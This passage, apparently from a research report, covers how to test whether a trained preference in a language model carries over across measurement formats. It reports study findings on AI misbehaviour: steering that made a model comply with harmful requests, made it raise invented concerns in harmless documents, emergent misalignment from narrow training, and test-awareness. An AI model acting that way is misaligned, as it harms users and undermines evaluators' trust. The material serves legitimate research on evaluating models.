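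Small samples also make it hard to tell a good model from a bad one. Eid analysed ratings of 80 managers made by the managers themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. The test of fit did not reject the model with any of the three rater groups as the reference (p = .30, .13 and .10).

Close agreement between methods can also cause estimation problems. Only about 2% of Koch and colleagues' data sets triggered warnings about the estimated relations between factors, but 2,306 of those 2,366 data sets came from simulations in which the methods agreed closely. When methods agree, the method factors have little left to explain, which probably makes them harder to estimate. A general edit would produce this kind of close agreement.

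### Dividing the variance by source

In generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, researchers average over methods. They treat the methods in a study as a sample from all those they might have used, estimate how much variance comes from each source, and calculate how closely the average would match one from a new sample of methods.

Hung's estimate that a coefficient of .80 would take about 38 instruments comes from this theory. The part of a model's distinctive ranking that holds on every instrument has a variance of 0.0279, the part that depends on the instrument has 0.1963, and the differences between repetitions have 0.3279. With n instruments and r repetitions of each, the generalisability coefficient is

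0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/n + 0.3279/(n × r))

For Hung's five instruments and five repetitions, this gives

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 / 0.0803 = 0.35

Extra repetitions help little because they reduce only the last term in the formula. With five instruments, the coefficient could never exceed 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393) = 0.42, even with unlimited repetitions. Adding instruments reduces both error terms. The next table compares three ways to allocate the same 25 answers per outcome.

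| Instruments | Repetitions of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.57 |

To reach 0.80, the two error terms must sum to at most a quarter of 0.0279, or about 0.0070. With five repetitions, they sum to 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.262 for a single instrument. Averaging over several instruments divides that sum by the number of instruments, so reaching 0.0070 takes 0.262 / 0.0070, or about 38, instruments.

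That number is imprecise because it depends on 0.0279, a small quantity estimated from five models. If the true value were twice as large, 19 instruments would be enough. The calculation also pools all 15 outcomes, and some, such as human oversight, would need far fewer instruments.

### Why 38 instruments is not a power calculation

An edit might be testable with fewer than 38 instruments, because the coefficient measures how well a study tells models apart, while testing an edit means comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. If ratings favour a certain task equally before and after the edit, subtracting one set of scores from the other removes the effect. The coefficient also does not reflect the size of the edit, which any power calculation needs.

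Hung's variances give a rough estimate of the difference this makes. The standardised scores have a total variance of about 1, so one unit is close to one standard deviation. Suppose the editor measures one outcome five times with each of five instruments, both before and after an edit. If everything specific to the instruments cancels, the average change has an error variance of 2 × 0.3279/25 = 0.026, or a standard error of 0.16. A change of 0.8, about five standard errors, would be easy to detect.

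The edit might instead change the instrument-specific part of the model's scores. In the worst case, that part would differ as much before and after the edit as it does between two unrelated models. This would add 2 × 0.1963/5 = 0.079 to the error variance and raise the standard error to 0.32, so the same change of 0.8 would be only 2.5 standard errors from zero.

Both cases have the same coefficient of 0.35, but they differ in how much an edit's effect varies from one instrument to another. Hung's study includes no edits, so an editor has to estimate that variation from edited models.

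### Predicting the change on a new method

With one edited copy, one sham and a handful of methods, a simpler calculation will usually do. The editor averages the changes on the untrained methods and uses the spread between them to predict the change on a method nobody has tried yet. For k untrained methods, the 95% prediction interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and t comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The changes for the invented Edit 1 were 0.9 in ratings, 1.0 in rankings, 0.7 in free text and 0.6 in costly choice. Their mean is 0.8, s is 0.183 and t is 3.18, so the interval is

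0.8 ± 3.18 × 0.183 × 1.118 = 0.8 ± 0.65

or roughly 0.15 to 1.45. A fifth method of the same kind should therefore show an increase, but it could be a very small one. The ordinary confidence interval, 0.51 to 1.09, is narrower because it concerns the average over all such methods. A claim that the edit would show up on the next method tried needs the wider interval.

The interval can also be used to test for a change specific to the trained format. Edit 1's change of 1.4 in pairwise choice falls just inside it. Training probably did add something specific to that format, but four methods are too few to establish this. For Edit 2, the changes on the untrained methods (0.1, 0.5, 0.0 and 0.1) give an interval from −0.61 to 0.96. The change of 1.6 in pairwise choice is far outside it, which is good evidence of a format-bound component. But the interval is too wide to rule out a sizeable change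 on a new method.

Adding methods narrows the interval, and removing one can make it include zero. Without ranking, the method most like the training format, Edit 1's interval runs from −0.03 to 1.49. With eight methods and the same mean and spread, it would run from 0.34 to 1.26. More repetitions narrow the interval only to the extent that random error caused the spread.

The calculation assumes that changes across methods are roughly normally distributed, which four numbers are too few to check. It also assumes that the new method is a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Koch and colleagues distinguish interchangeable methods, such as several classmates rating the same pupil, from structurally different ones, such as a pupil and a parent. Five wordings of a rating question are interchangeable, but a rating and a choice that requires giving something up are not. The interval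 is most believable for a new method that resembles some of those already used, and it is a poor guide to a long agentic task if every method so far was a short question.

Errors that the methods share are a further problem, because they move all the changes together without adding to the spread. If the method-specific parts of the four changes correlate at .5, the interval for a new method that doesn't share their errors should be about 1.6 times as wide, from −0.25 to 1.85. If the shared error is a general tendency to favour everything, the editor can remove much of it by first subtracting the change in the control preferences from the change in the target for each method. For Edit 3, which raised ratings of the target and the controls equally, this would leave no change.

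The interval describes one trained copy of the model. To estimate the effect of the training itself, the editor can train several copies, average the results from the untrained methods within each copy, and compute a new interval from those averages. Three copies with averages of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.95 for the training's average effect on these methods.

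## When a preference is trained in one format, does it show up in others?

The three invented edits had a score for every method, but real experiments have produced only some of these scores. The utility-control experiment, for instance, tested its edit mostly in the training format. Other studies have changed a model in one way and measured it in another. None of the studies described here measures one edited preference by all five methods, before and after the edit, with control preferences and a sham edit, but they give some idea of how far a change can spread.

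### From choices to reported weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights.

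The researchers then measured the weights in two ways. They had the models make new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they showed the models similar pairs of options and asked them to state the weight given to each attribute instead of choosing.

The weights behind GPT-4o's choices correlated at .84 with the target weights, so the training had worked. The weights it reported correlated at .54 with the weights behind its choices. For GPT-4o-mini, the two figures were .87 and .50. Before fine-tuning, the two models' reported weights correlated with the new weights at only .10 and −.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't guessing what most people want in a condo.

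The random weights rule out much of what a sham edit would rule out. A new preference for the letter A, or a more decisive way of answering, could not make 500 reported numbers correlate with 500 random weights, so the result is good evidence against a change confined to two-letter questions. But the reports still share a lot with the training questions, including the character, the attributes and the lack of consequences. They would score about 5 out of 7 on the earlier table of shared features, the same as a rating.

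In a second round, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini, not far below .80, the highest figure they cite for people reporting their own weights. This training included nothing about the test characters' weights, so the models must already have learned those weights from the choices but been poor at putting them into numbers. An editor who stopped after the first round would have underestimated how far the edit had spread, because the method relied on the models' ability to report weights as numbers.

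The researchers also tested the models on new characters, for whom the fine-tuning had set no preferences. Before the second round, GPT-4o's reports and choices for these characters correlated at .46. The correlation for the edited preferences was .54, so they carried over to the reports about as well as the model's existing preferences did. The .46 is a more useful baseline than a perfect correlation of 1.

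The study did not include a choice that required the model to give something up. The preferences it trained belonged to characters, so it doesn't show whether a model trained to choose as Macbeth would choose differently when not playing a character. It also didn't test the reverse, by teaching a model to report a character's preference weights and then testing its choices.

### Similar choices, different reports

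Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and tested them several times during training. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, instead of changing all of a model's weights. The table compares the GPT models with two stages of one of these training runs. The correlations were calculated slightly differently in the two studies, but the methods are similar enough for the results to be compared.

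| Model | New choices and target weights | Reported weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .84 | .54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .87 | .50 |
| Qwen3-32B, early checkpoint | .82 | .25 |
| Qwen3-32B, late checkpoint | .92 | .83 |

Between the two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B, the score in the trained format rose by .10, while the score in the untrained format rose by .58. Someone relying on the trained format alone, who stopped training when the choices looked good, would have had a model that could barely report the preferences behind them.

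More training doesn't always help, though. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all reached about .9 on choices, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The 4B and 8B models' reports tended to contradict their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain. In the Gemma-4 family, only the 31B model learned to report its preferences accurately, and its report score rose together with its choice score.

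The .83 is probably also a best case, because Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings and picked the one with the highest average of the choice and report scores. This selection doesn't undermine their main purpose, which was to obtain one model with accurate reports and one without, but it makes .83 a poor forecast for a new edit.

How well the model could report its preferences also depended on which layers the researchers trained. When they trained all 40 layers of the 14B model, it could not report its preferences accurately. Its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and no better than chance when they trained only the later ones. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that put information into words to use it. If so, two edits could produce the same choices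 but spread to different extents because the editor trained different layers.

In a single run, Qwen3-32B's reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early collapse, when the model could reason before answering. An editor can easily add this condition, but it makes the report less independent of the choices, because the model could work out what it would choose in a few cases and infer the weights from that.

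### A stored description or a shared cause?

Accurate reports do not show whether the preference itself changed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on choices could also have updated what the model has stored about its preferences. When asked for its weights, the model would then look up a fact without access to the process that makes its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In this report's terms, the model would have acquired a learned self-description from examples of choices.

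Atkinson and colleagues tested this by looking inside the models. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the same data for one new character, with one adapter on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. Both produced good choices, but only the adapter on the late checkpoint produced accurate reports. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns by cosine similarity.

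The average similarity was .34 for adapters with accurate reports and .08 for the others, a difference with a 95% interval of .16 to .36. To check that these patterns were causal, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. Adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their full effect. In those models, choices and reports seem to depend partly on the same stored preference, which is evidence against the reports relying on a separate description.

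The similarity scores overlap too much to classify a single model, so the evidence applies only to groups of models. The adapters were also attached to different checkpoints, which may have differed in other ways. Within the early checkpoint, characters with more similar patterns had only slightly more accurate reports (r = .20).

*Looking Inward* (2024) reported an earlier result that supports the same conclusion. Its models first learned to predict their own behaviour, and when further training changed that behaviour, their predictions changed too. This is weak evidence of a general change, though, because asking a model to predict its behaviour is so close to asking the original question.

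### Changing the choice from inside

Steering can change a preference without training the model on any answer format, so in principle it separates the edit from the test. Gilg and colleagues began with pairwise choices among 6,000 tasks and fitted a utility to each task. They then recorded the activations of Gemma-3-27B at the end of each task's prompt, written here as a list of numbers x, and used 4,000 of the tasks to fit

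predicted utility = w · x + b

The numbers in w define a direction in the space of activations. Predicted and measured utilities correlated at .87 for tasks left out of the fit, and at .83 when their whole topic was left out too. This is the direction that moved Gemma's choices from about 1% to 99%. Steering only one of the two tasks moved them roughly half as much.

Other measures also changed. The rise in self-rated willingness is hard to interpret because Gilg and colleagues present it as an example, not as an average over many tasks. They tested safety behaviour more systematically. Adding the direction throughout the prompt raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it lowered compliance with harmless ones from 100% to 70%. In long documents with no ethical problem, subtracting it from one passage made the model raise an invented concern 49% of the time,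 compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage of similar length.

So steering clearly affects more than pairwise choice, but it also affects more than one preference. Someone editing a model to prefer creative work does not want it to comply with harmful requests too. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, which suggests that it represents something like a general sense of "good". In the choice experiments, steering targets a particular task only because the researchers add the direction to the words that describe that task. However, steering did not make the model's ordinary persona sound more evil.

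A similar problem appears in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which injected a direction for good or bad feeling into several models. In five of them, this direction changed forced choices more than directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow did. But attaching it to visits by a character, Maya, changed the model's own choice about as much as attaching it to the model's visits. It also changed the model's predictions about another character, Sam, at least as much as it changed the model's stated preference. The injected direction apparently affected how the model evaluated the thing described, regardless of who was choosing.

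Numerical ratings respond to steering too. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models along the direction for a concept, and the model's self-rating of that concept moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. Because the steering covered the conversation, the question and the answer, this test can't show whether steering changed a state that existed before the question. The directions also didn't come from choices between tasks. The missing experiment would apply steering at the words "write ten metaphors" in Gemma, then ask for a rating, a ranking and a paragraph about that task.

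Fine-tuning may not spread in the same way as steering, for two reasons. First, removing this direction from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, so Gemma can evidently choose without it. Second, in Qwen-3.5-122B, a direction found by the same procedure predicted utilities even better (.95) but barely moved choices in a pilot with ten pairs. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to behave as a sadist, the original direction no longer predicted its utilities (r = −.10), although in Gemma such directions usually carried over to personas created by a prompt. A preference instilled by fine-tuning may therefore depend on different parts of the network.

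### Prompts that change words more than behaviour

Persona prompts provide the clearest case of limited transfer. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) told 12 models to be either highly agreeable or highly self-controlled, using three wordings of each persona. The models answered questionnaires covering six traits and also did a behavioural task. For agreeableness, they answered moral dilemmas and were scored on how often they gave up their answer after seeing a user's conflicting opinion. For self-control, they played a card game in which turning over more cards meant taking more risk.

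The researchers used logistic regression to test how well the scores predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. The table gives the range of standardised coefficients across the three ways of writing the persona.

| Persona | Matching self-report | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (giving in to the user) |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

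These coefficients are not sizes of change, but they can be roughly converted. If a score has a normal distribution with the same spread in both conditions, and the conditions have equal numbers of answers, a gap of d standard deviations gives a coefficient of

β = d √(1 + d²/4)

The coefficient of 3.95 that Han and colleagues report for agreeableness then corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations. The largest behavioural coefficient, 0.32, corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The first conversion is only approximate because the self-report regression includes all six traits at once, but that can't explain such a large difference.

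Han and colleagues conclude that the personas changed how the models described themselves without reliably changing how they acted. This is consistent with the models having learned only a new self-description, but the study has no positive control to show that the tasks can detect the intended change. The researchers chose the tasks because agreeable people tend to conform and self-controlled people tend to take fewer risks. In models without an assigned persona, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people. The card game may not measure self-control in a language model. Instructing the models to play cautiously would at least have shown whether prompts can change how they play.

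On the questionnaires, the coefficient for conscientiousness under the self-controlled persona was 4.2 to 4.8, higher than the one for self-regulation. The two traits are related in people, so it is reasonable for both to change somewhat, but someone editing a model could not claim from these results to have changed self-regulation in particular.

Prompting has had mixed results in changing choices elsewhere too, as when *Mind the Gap* put a model's own ranking of values in the system prompt. The rest of the prompt can also determine whether an edit has any effect. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) changed forced-choice answers by steering along personality directions, but a character description in the prompt outweighed the steering. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments, steering outweighed the prompt, and even an evil persona chose harmless tasks. Someone who edits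 a preference and finds that two methods disagree should therefore check whether their prompts describe the model differently before blaming the response format.

### From short answers to summaries and emails

A change may also weaken when the model moves to a different kind of task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) studied 36 preferences that a user might have about writing, such as a formal tone, rhyme or emojis. For each style, they used answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They averaged a model's activations over answers with the style and subtracted the average over answers without it. They then added the resulting vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B while the models wrote summaries and emails.

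Many styles became weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. In both models, second-person writing and the use of headers carried over poorly, but the style of a tweet became much more pronounced. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the vectors may capture task-dependent features of a style.

That is plausible, but the scoring changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The researchers also chose each vector's strength by trying many settings on just five of the short questions, so some decline was likely even on new questions of the same kind. They compared steered scores rather than gains over unsteered text. A summary is already closer to a tweet than an answer about coffee is, which might explain why some styles seemed to grow stronger.

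An editor could separate these explanations by having one judge score all the texts on the same scale, including unsteered texts of both kinds and answers to new short questions. If steering added 40 points to new short answers but only 15 to summaries, the change of task would account for the loss.

Training can also change more behaviour than intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on narrow bad examples leads to broader misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that researchers have produced this effect in many model families, using incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless or unrelated data. The reported rate of misbehaviour depends on the data, the model and the training setup. Two models with the same rate may also misbehave in entirely different ways, just as two different preference edits can have the same transfer ratio. The paper therefore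 compares eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets, using the same training and testing procedure.

These results show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not whether those effects spread more easily to new subjects or to new formats. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) could answer this for misalignment because it crosses three subject areas with four kinds of task. Each of the 12 combinations has a good and a bad version that differ only in the responses.

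A test of a preference edit could use the same layout, with the five methods in place of the kinds of task. Suppose the subject areas are writing, music and design, and the editor uses pairwise choices about writing to train the model to prefer creative work. Of the other 14 combinations of subject and method, four share the training subject, two share the training method and eight share neither. If the target preference rises by 0.9 standard deviations in pairwise choices about music and design but by only 0.1 in the other methods, even when they ask about writing, then the change has spread to new subjects but not to new formats.

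## Can a real change fail the test, or a superficial one pass it?

Testing an edit by several methods works only if real changes in preference show up in all of them and superficial changes don't, and neither is certain. Experiments on people show that two careful methods of measuring a person's preference can give opposite rankings of the same two options, even when nobody has tried to change it.

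### Two bets in opposite orders

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets. One pair had a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

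The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. If a single set of values determined both answers, students who picked the safe bet would also ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot every time they had picked the safe bet. Picking the long shot and asking more for the safe bet was rare, and 83% of the students never did it.

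Carelessness probably doesn't explain these reversals. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and gave every answer three times. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. The researchers then tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers, if necessary by describing how someone could exploit them. For example, a student might value the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $4, but prefer to play the safe bet. They would buy the long shot for $8, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $4, losing $4 every round. Two of the 11 still stood by their answers.

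A further experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, suggests how a real change could fail a test with several methods. More students picked the safe bet when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and the difference in losses correlated at .82 across pairs with the number who picked the safe bet. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of possible winnings correlated at .55 with the number who priced the long shot higher, but at only −.03 with choices. If a treatment had stopped these students worrying about losses, their attitude to risk would really have changed, but only their choices would have shown it, so the change would have failed the test as format-bound.

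Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, attribute reversals mainly to people overpricing long shots. They explain this by scale compatibility, which means that people give payoffs more weight when the answer is also an amount of money. Something similar might happen when a model has to state how many points it would give up for a task. Methods also differ in how much context affects them. Context influences people's choices more than their willingness to pay, which *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* tries to explain.

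Before changing the model, an editor can find out what each method responds to by varying one feature of the tasks at a time, such as their length or how much invention they require, and seeing which scores change. If free-text scores never respond to length, then finding no change in them after the edit is not evidence against a changed preference for short tasks. The positive control used earlier, an instruction to love creative work, could miss this insensitivity to length because it tests whether each method responds to the whole preference at once.

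Many psychologists draw the more radical conclusion from reversals that people often construct their preferences while answering, so there may be no single ranking for the two methods to reveal (described in Slovic, 1995, *The construction of preference*). Simon et al. (2008) provide some evidence for this view. They found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shift had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A rating taken straight after a choice could therefore agree with it only because the person had just constructed a ranking while choosing. The same could happen with a model that answers both questions in one conversation.

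### When noise looks like a conflict

Before concluding that no stable preference exists, a researcher has to rule out random error. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to do this with a simple model. It assumes that each student prefers the safe bet with probability p, and that the same preference underlies both choosing between the bets and pricing them. Random errors reverse the answer at one fixed rate in choices and another in prices. In their first experiment, the answers fell into four groups, according to which bet the student chose and which the student priced higher.

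| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the safe bet | a = .085 | b = .425 |
| Picked the long shot | c = .031 | d = .459 |

If errors were the only cause of disagreement, then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The right-hand side is about .29, but p(1 − p) is at most .25 (when p is one half), so no value of p fits the data.

That rules out fixed error rates, but not every kind of noise. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) let the noise differ between choices and prices and from person to person. They require only that errors push an answer up as often as down. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the long shot, chooses erratically and sets prices precisely. They will pick the safe bet nearly half the time but almost never price it higher. Under these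 assumptions, stable preferences can produce any percentages for picking the safe bet and pricing it higher, as long as the two differ by no more than 50 points. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students picked the safe bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time, a difference of 39 points, so those percentages don't rule out a stable preference.

The students' reports count against this explanation. When students picked the safe bet, they rated the strength of their preference on a four-point scale, averaging 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't. If they had been choosing almost at random when they reversed, they should have reported weaker preferences.

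O'Donoghue and colleagues applied stricter versions of their test to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 others in which the same people gave both choices and valuations. Between 80% and 90% were consistent with stable preferences. But when they used the link between each person's choices and valuations, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. This more powerful test assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, so some of the rejections could be due to that assumption being wrong. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest.

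When methods disagree, noise and a real difference between the methods may both contribute. *Preference Reversals* (Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015) found that people took longer over the choices they later reversed. It argues that noise causes the reversals and that overpricing explains why most go the same way.

O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that many repeated answers from one individual would allow a direct test, though experiments almost never have them. A language model is easier to test than a person because an editor can collect hundreds of answers from one copy of it. If the model has a single preference and the noise is symmetric, the same task should come out ahead more than half the time in both choices and ratings. A model that picks metaphors over sorting in 60% of choices and rates them higher in 95% of trials could have a single preference, with more noise in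 its choices than in its ratings. If it rated metaphors higher in only 30% of trials, the two methods would conflict, provided the editor had already removed habits such as favouring the first option.

Noise can also make a general change look confined to one method. Suppose an edit moves a model's preference for metaphors from −1 to +1, measured in standard deviations of the noise in its ratings, and its choices are four times as noisy. If the noise is normally distributed, the same shift in preference raises the share of trials in which metaphors get the higher rating from 16% to 84%, but raises the share of choices for metaphors only from 40% to 60%.

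### Several orderings in one model

Answers can conflict within a single method too. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items on each of four subjects: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Cycles like this were too common for one ranking with independent noise to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and option order fixed.

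Several consistent rankings can produce a cycle between them. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from each of these orderings:

- metaphors, sorting, crossword clues
- sorting, crossword clues, metaphors
- crossword clues, metaphors, sorting

It will then pick metaphors over sorting, sorting over crossword clues, and crossword clues over metaphors, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fit such mixtures with

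P(i over j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(u_ik − u_jk)))]

where the sum runs over the orderings k. Here π_k is the probability of answering from ordering k, α_k is the share of random answers within it, and u_ik is the utility it gives to item i.

In most combinations of model and subject, mixtures of up to five orderings predicted the pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But in nine of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture was essentially a single ordering. For jokes, the fit produced more than one ordering for five of the seven models, but prediction improved little or not at all.

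Extra orderings may not reflect competing values, since they also appeared on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which looks like persistent confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors correlated across items. The result is good evidence that one utility per item is too simple a description of many models, but weaker evidence that those models contain several sets of values.

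If some models do have several orderings, an edit could change how often the model uses each one without changing the orderings themselves. Suppose a model uses an ordering that favours creative work for 60% of pairwise questions, and the edit raises this to 90%. If the model already used that ordering for 95% of free-text prompts, the free-text score would barely rise, even though the change was real. An editor can look for signs of multiple orderings in the spread of repeated ratings. A model that gives sorting a 2 in half its trials and a 5 in the other half has the same average as one that alternates between 3 and 4, but it is much more likely to be using two orderings.

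### A preference in which context?

Pairwise choices are fairly robust to rewording, but changing the surrounding task can affect them more. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no writing task. The prompt set the context before the options, then told the model to reason within it before answering A or B. In one experiment, the models compared countries on qualities such as having better vibes or being more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the sampling temperature.

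In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and the shutdown of an AI. The researchers fitted utilities separately for each context, with "no change" set to zero, and divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate. They then compared the largest and smallest rates across the five contexts for each pair of outcomes. The median ratio of largest to smallest ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averaged 2.47 over the five models.

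The 2.47 ratio overstates the difference an editor should expect between two contexts. It compares the largest and smallest of five estimates, so random error alone would push it above 1. The typical ratio between two contexts was 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which may be why the most variable 5% of pairs differed by a factor of 38 or more on average. This should be less of a problem for the exchange rate between human lives and large sums of money, but that rate still varied by a median factor of 1.89.

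The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of .96. However, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation can stay high when the order within each kind of outcome changes, if the differences between kinds are large. Some of these shifts would matter in a safety assessment. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a vlog script and in none in the other three contexts.

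These results make it doubtful that a model has a single exchange rate between two outcomes that an edit could change. It is safer to claim that a model prefers one outcome to another than to claim by how much. Making a model prefer creative to repetitive tasks requires less stability across contexts than making it value ten metaphors at exactly three points. Even for a claim about order, the bare question used in most studies is only one context, and of the five contexts Trhlik and colleagues compared, it produced the second most unusual utilities, after the Reddit post.

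Trhlik and colleagues recommend limiting conclusions to the contexts tested or studying the variation between them. In the running example, the editor could claim that, in English and without a persona, the edited model prefers creative tasks when someone asks it directly, when it plans a user's working day and when it picks its own work from a set of files. Gilg and colleagues found that a persona can change preferences too. The editor would measure the preference in each context before and after the edit, because it can differ between contexts even when the change is the same. If the score rises from 0.2 to 1.0 when the model plans someone's day and from 0.9 to 1.7 when it picks its own work, the edit has added 0.8 in both.

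If editors could choose any context, one whose edit worked only on two-letter questions could claim a preference "in the context of two-letter questions", and no edit would ever fail. Editors therefore have to name the contexts before the edit and choose situations that someone cares about for their own sake, such as planning a day. The methods must still agree within each context.

Context effects also have two possible causes, which Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate. The model's preferences may differ between contexts, or the model may be predicting what someone writing a vlog would want to say. These predictions would still affect what users receive, but an edit aimed at the model's own preferences might leave them unchanged.

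### When all the methods share a cause

Human bets also illustrate the opposite error. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like their choices, depend mainly on the probabilities. A researcher who used only choices and ratings would probably have found that both favoured the safe bet and reported that two methods converged on one preference. Asking people to price the bets as well would have shown that the agreement came partly from a shared way of processing the bets. In an edited model, a shared cause can affect even more methods.

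A superficial change might pass the test if the model has memorised a description of itself. Choices that have a downside for the model are supposed to expose this, but they may not if the prompt offers "a creative task" and "a repetitive task" by name. A model that has learned "I prefer creative work" can retrieve that sentence, choose the creative task and do it. The editor therefore needs an indirect task that never mentions creativity, repetition or preference. For example, the model could receive a mixed queue of short jobs, with permission to move on from each kind at any point. The score would compare how many metaphors it writes before moving on with how many lists it sorts. The unedited model must do the same task for comparison, since the counts may differ only because metaphors take longer.

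A superficial change can also pass if training teaches the model a general positive tone towards the topic. A model that learned to favour anything creative in any question would choose creative tasks more often, rate them higher and write about them more warmly, without being any more inclined to do creative work. Control preferences such as short over long tasks wouldn't reveal this, because they have nothing to do with creativity. The editor needs controls that involve the topic but not the preference. For example, the editor could describe a designer and a bookkeeper with identical attendance records and ask the model which is more punctual. The editor could also ask which of two tasks, writing metaphors or sorting, the model would keep and, in a separate conversation, which it would hand to a colleague. A model that prefers writing metaphors should keep the metaphors and hand over the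 sorting, but one that favours the creative option in any question may name the metaphors both times.

| Check | General change | Memorised self-description | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed queue, topic never named | More metaphors, fewer sorted lists | Little change | Little change |
| Keep one task, hand over the other | Keeps metaphors, hands over sorting | Keeps metaphors, hands over sorting | May name metaphors both times |
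| Designer or bookkeeper more punctual | No change | No change | Favours the designer |

The predictions are idealised, but they show why no single check is enough. The keep-or-hand-over question detects a superficial change that is only a positive tone, but not one that is only a memorised self-description. The punctuality question is similar.

If a single judge model scores text higher whenever creative work comes up, it will raise the scores of both the essays and the open sessions. The editor can use a different scorer, and can also replace task names with neutral placeholders so that the judge scores what the model wrote about the task or did with it. The edited model may also recognise every method as a test, so at least one measurement should come from work that looks like ordinary use. Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for this possibility in their choice experiments.

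### If a self-description guides every choice

Suppose the edited model passes all these tests, including the mixed queue, and the editor later discovers that a stored self-description produced the results. Whenever the model gets a task, it classifies the task as creative or repetitive, retrieves "I prefer creative work" and acts on it. People disagree about whether such a change is superficial.

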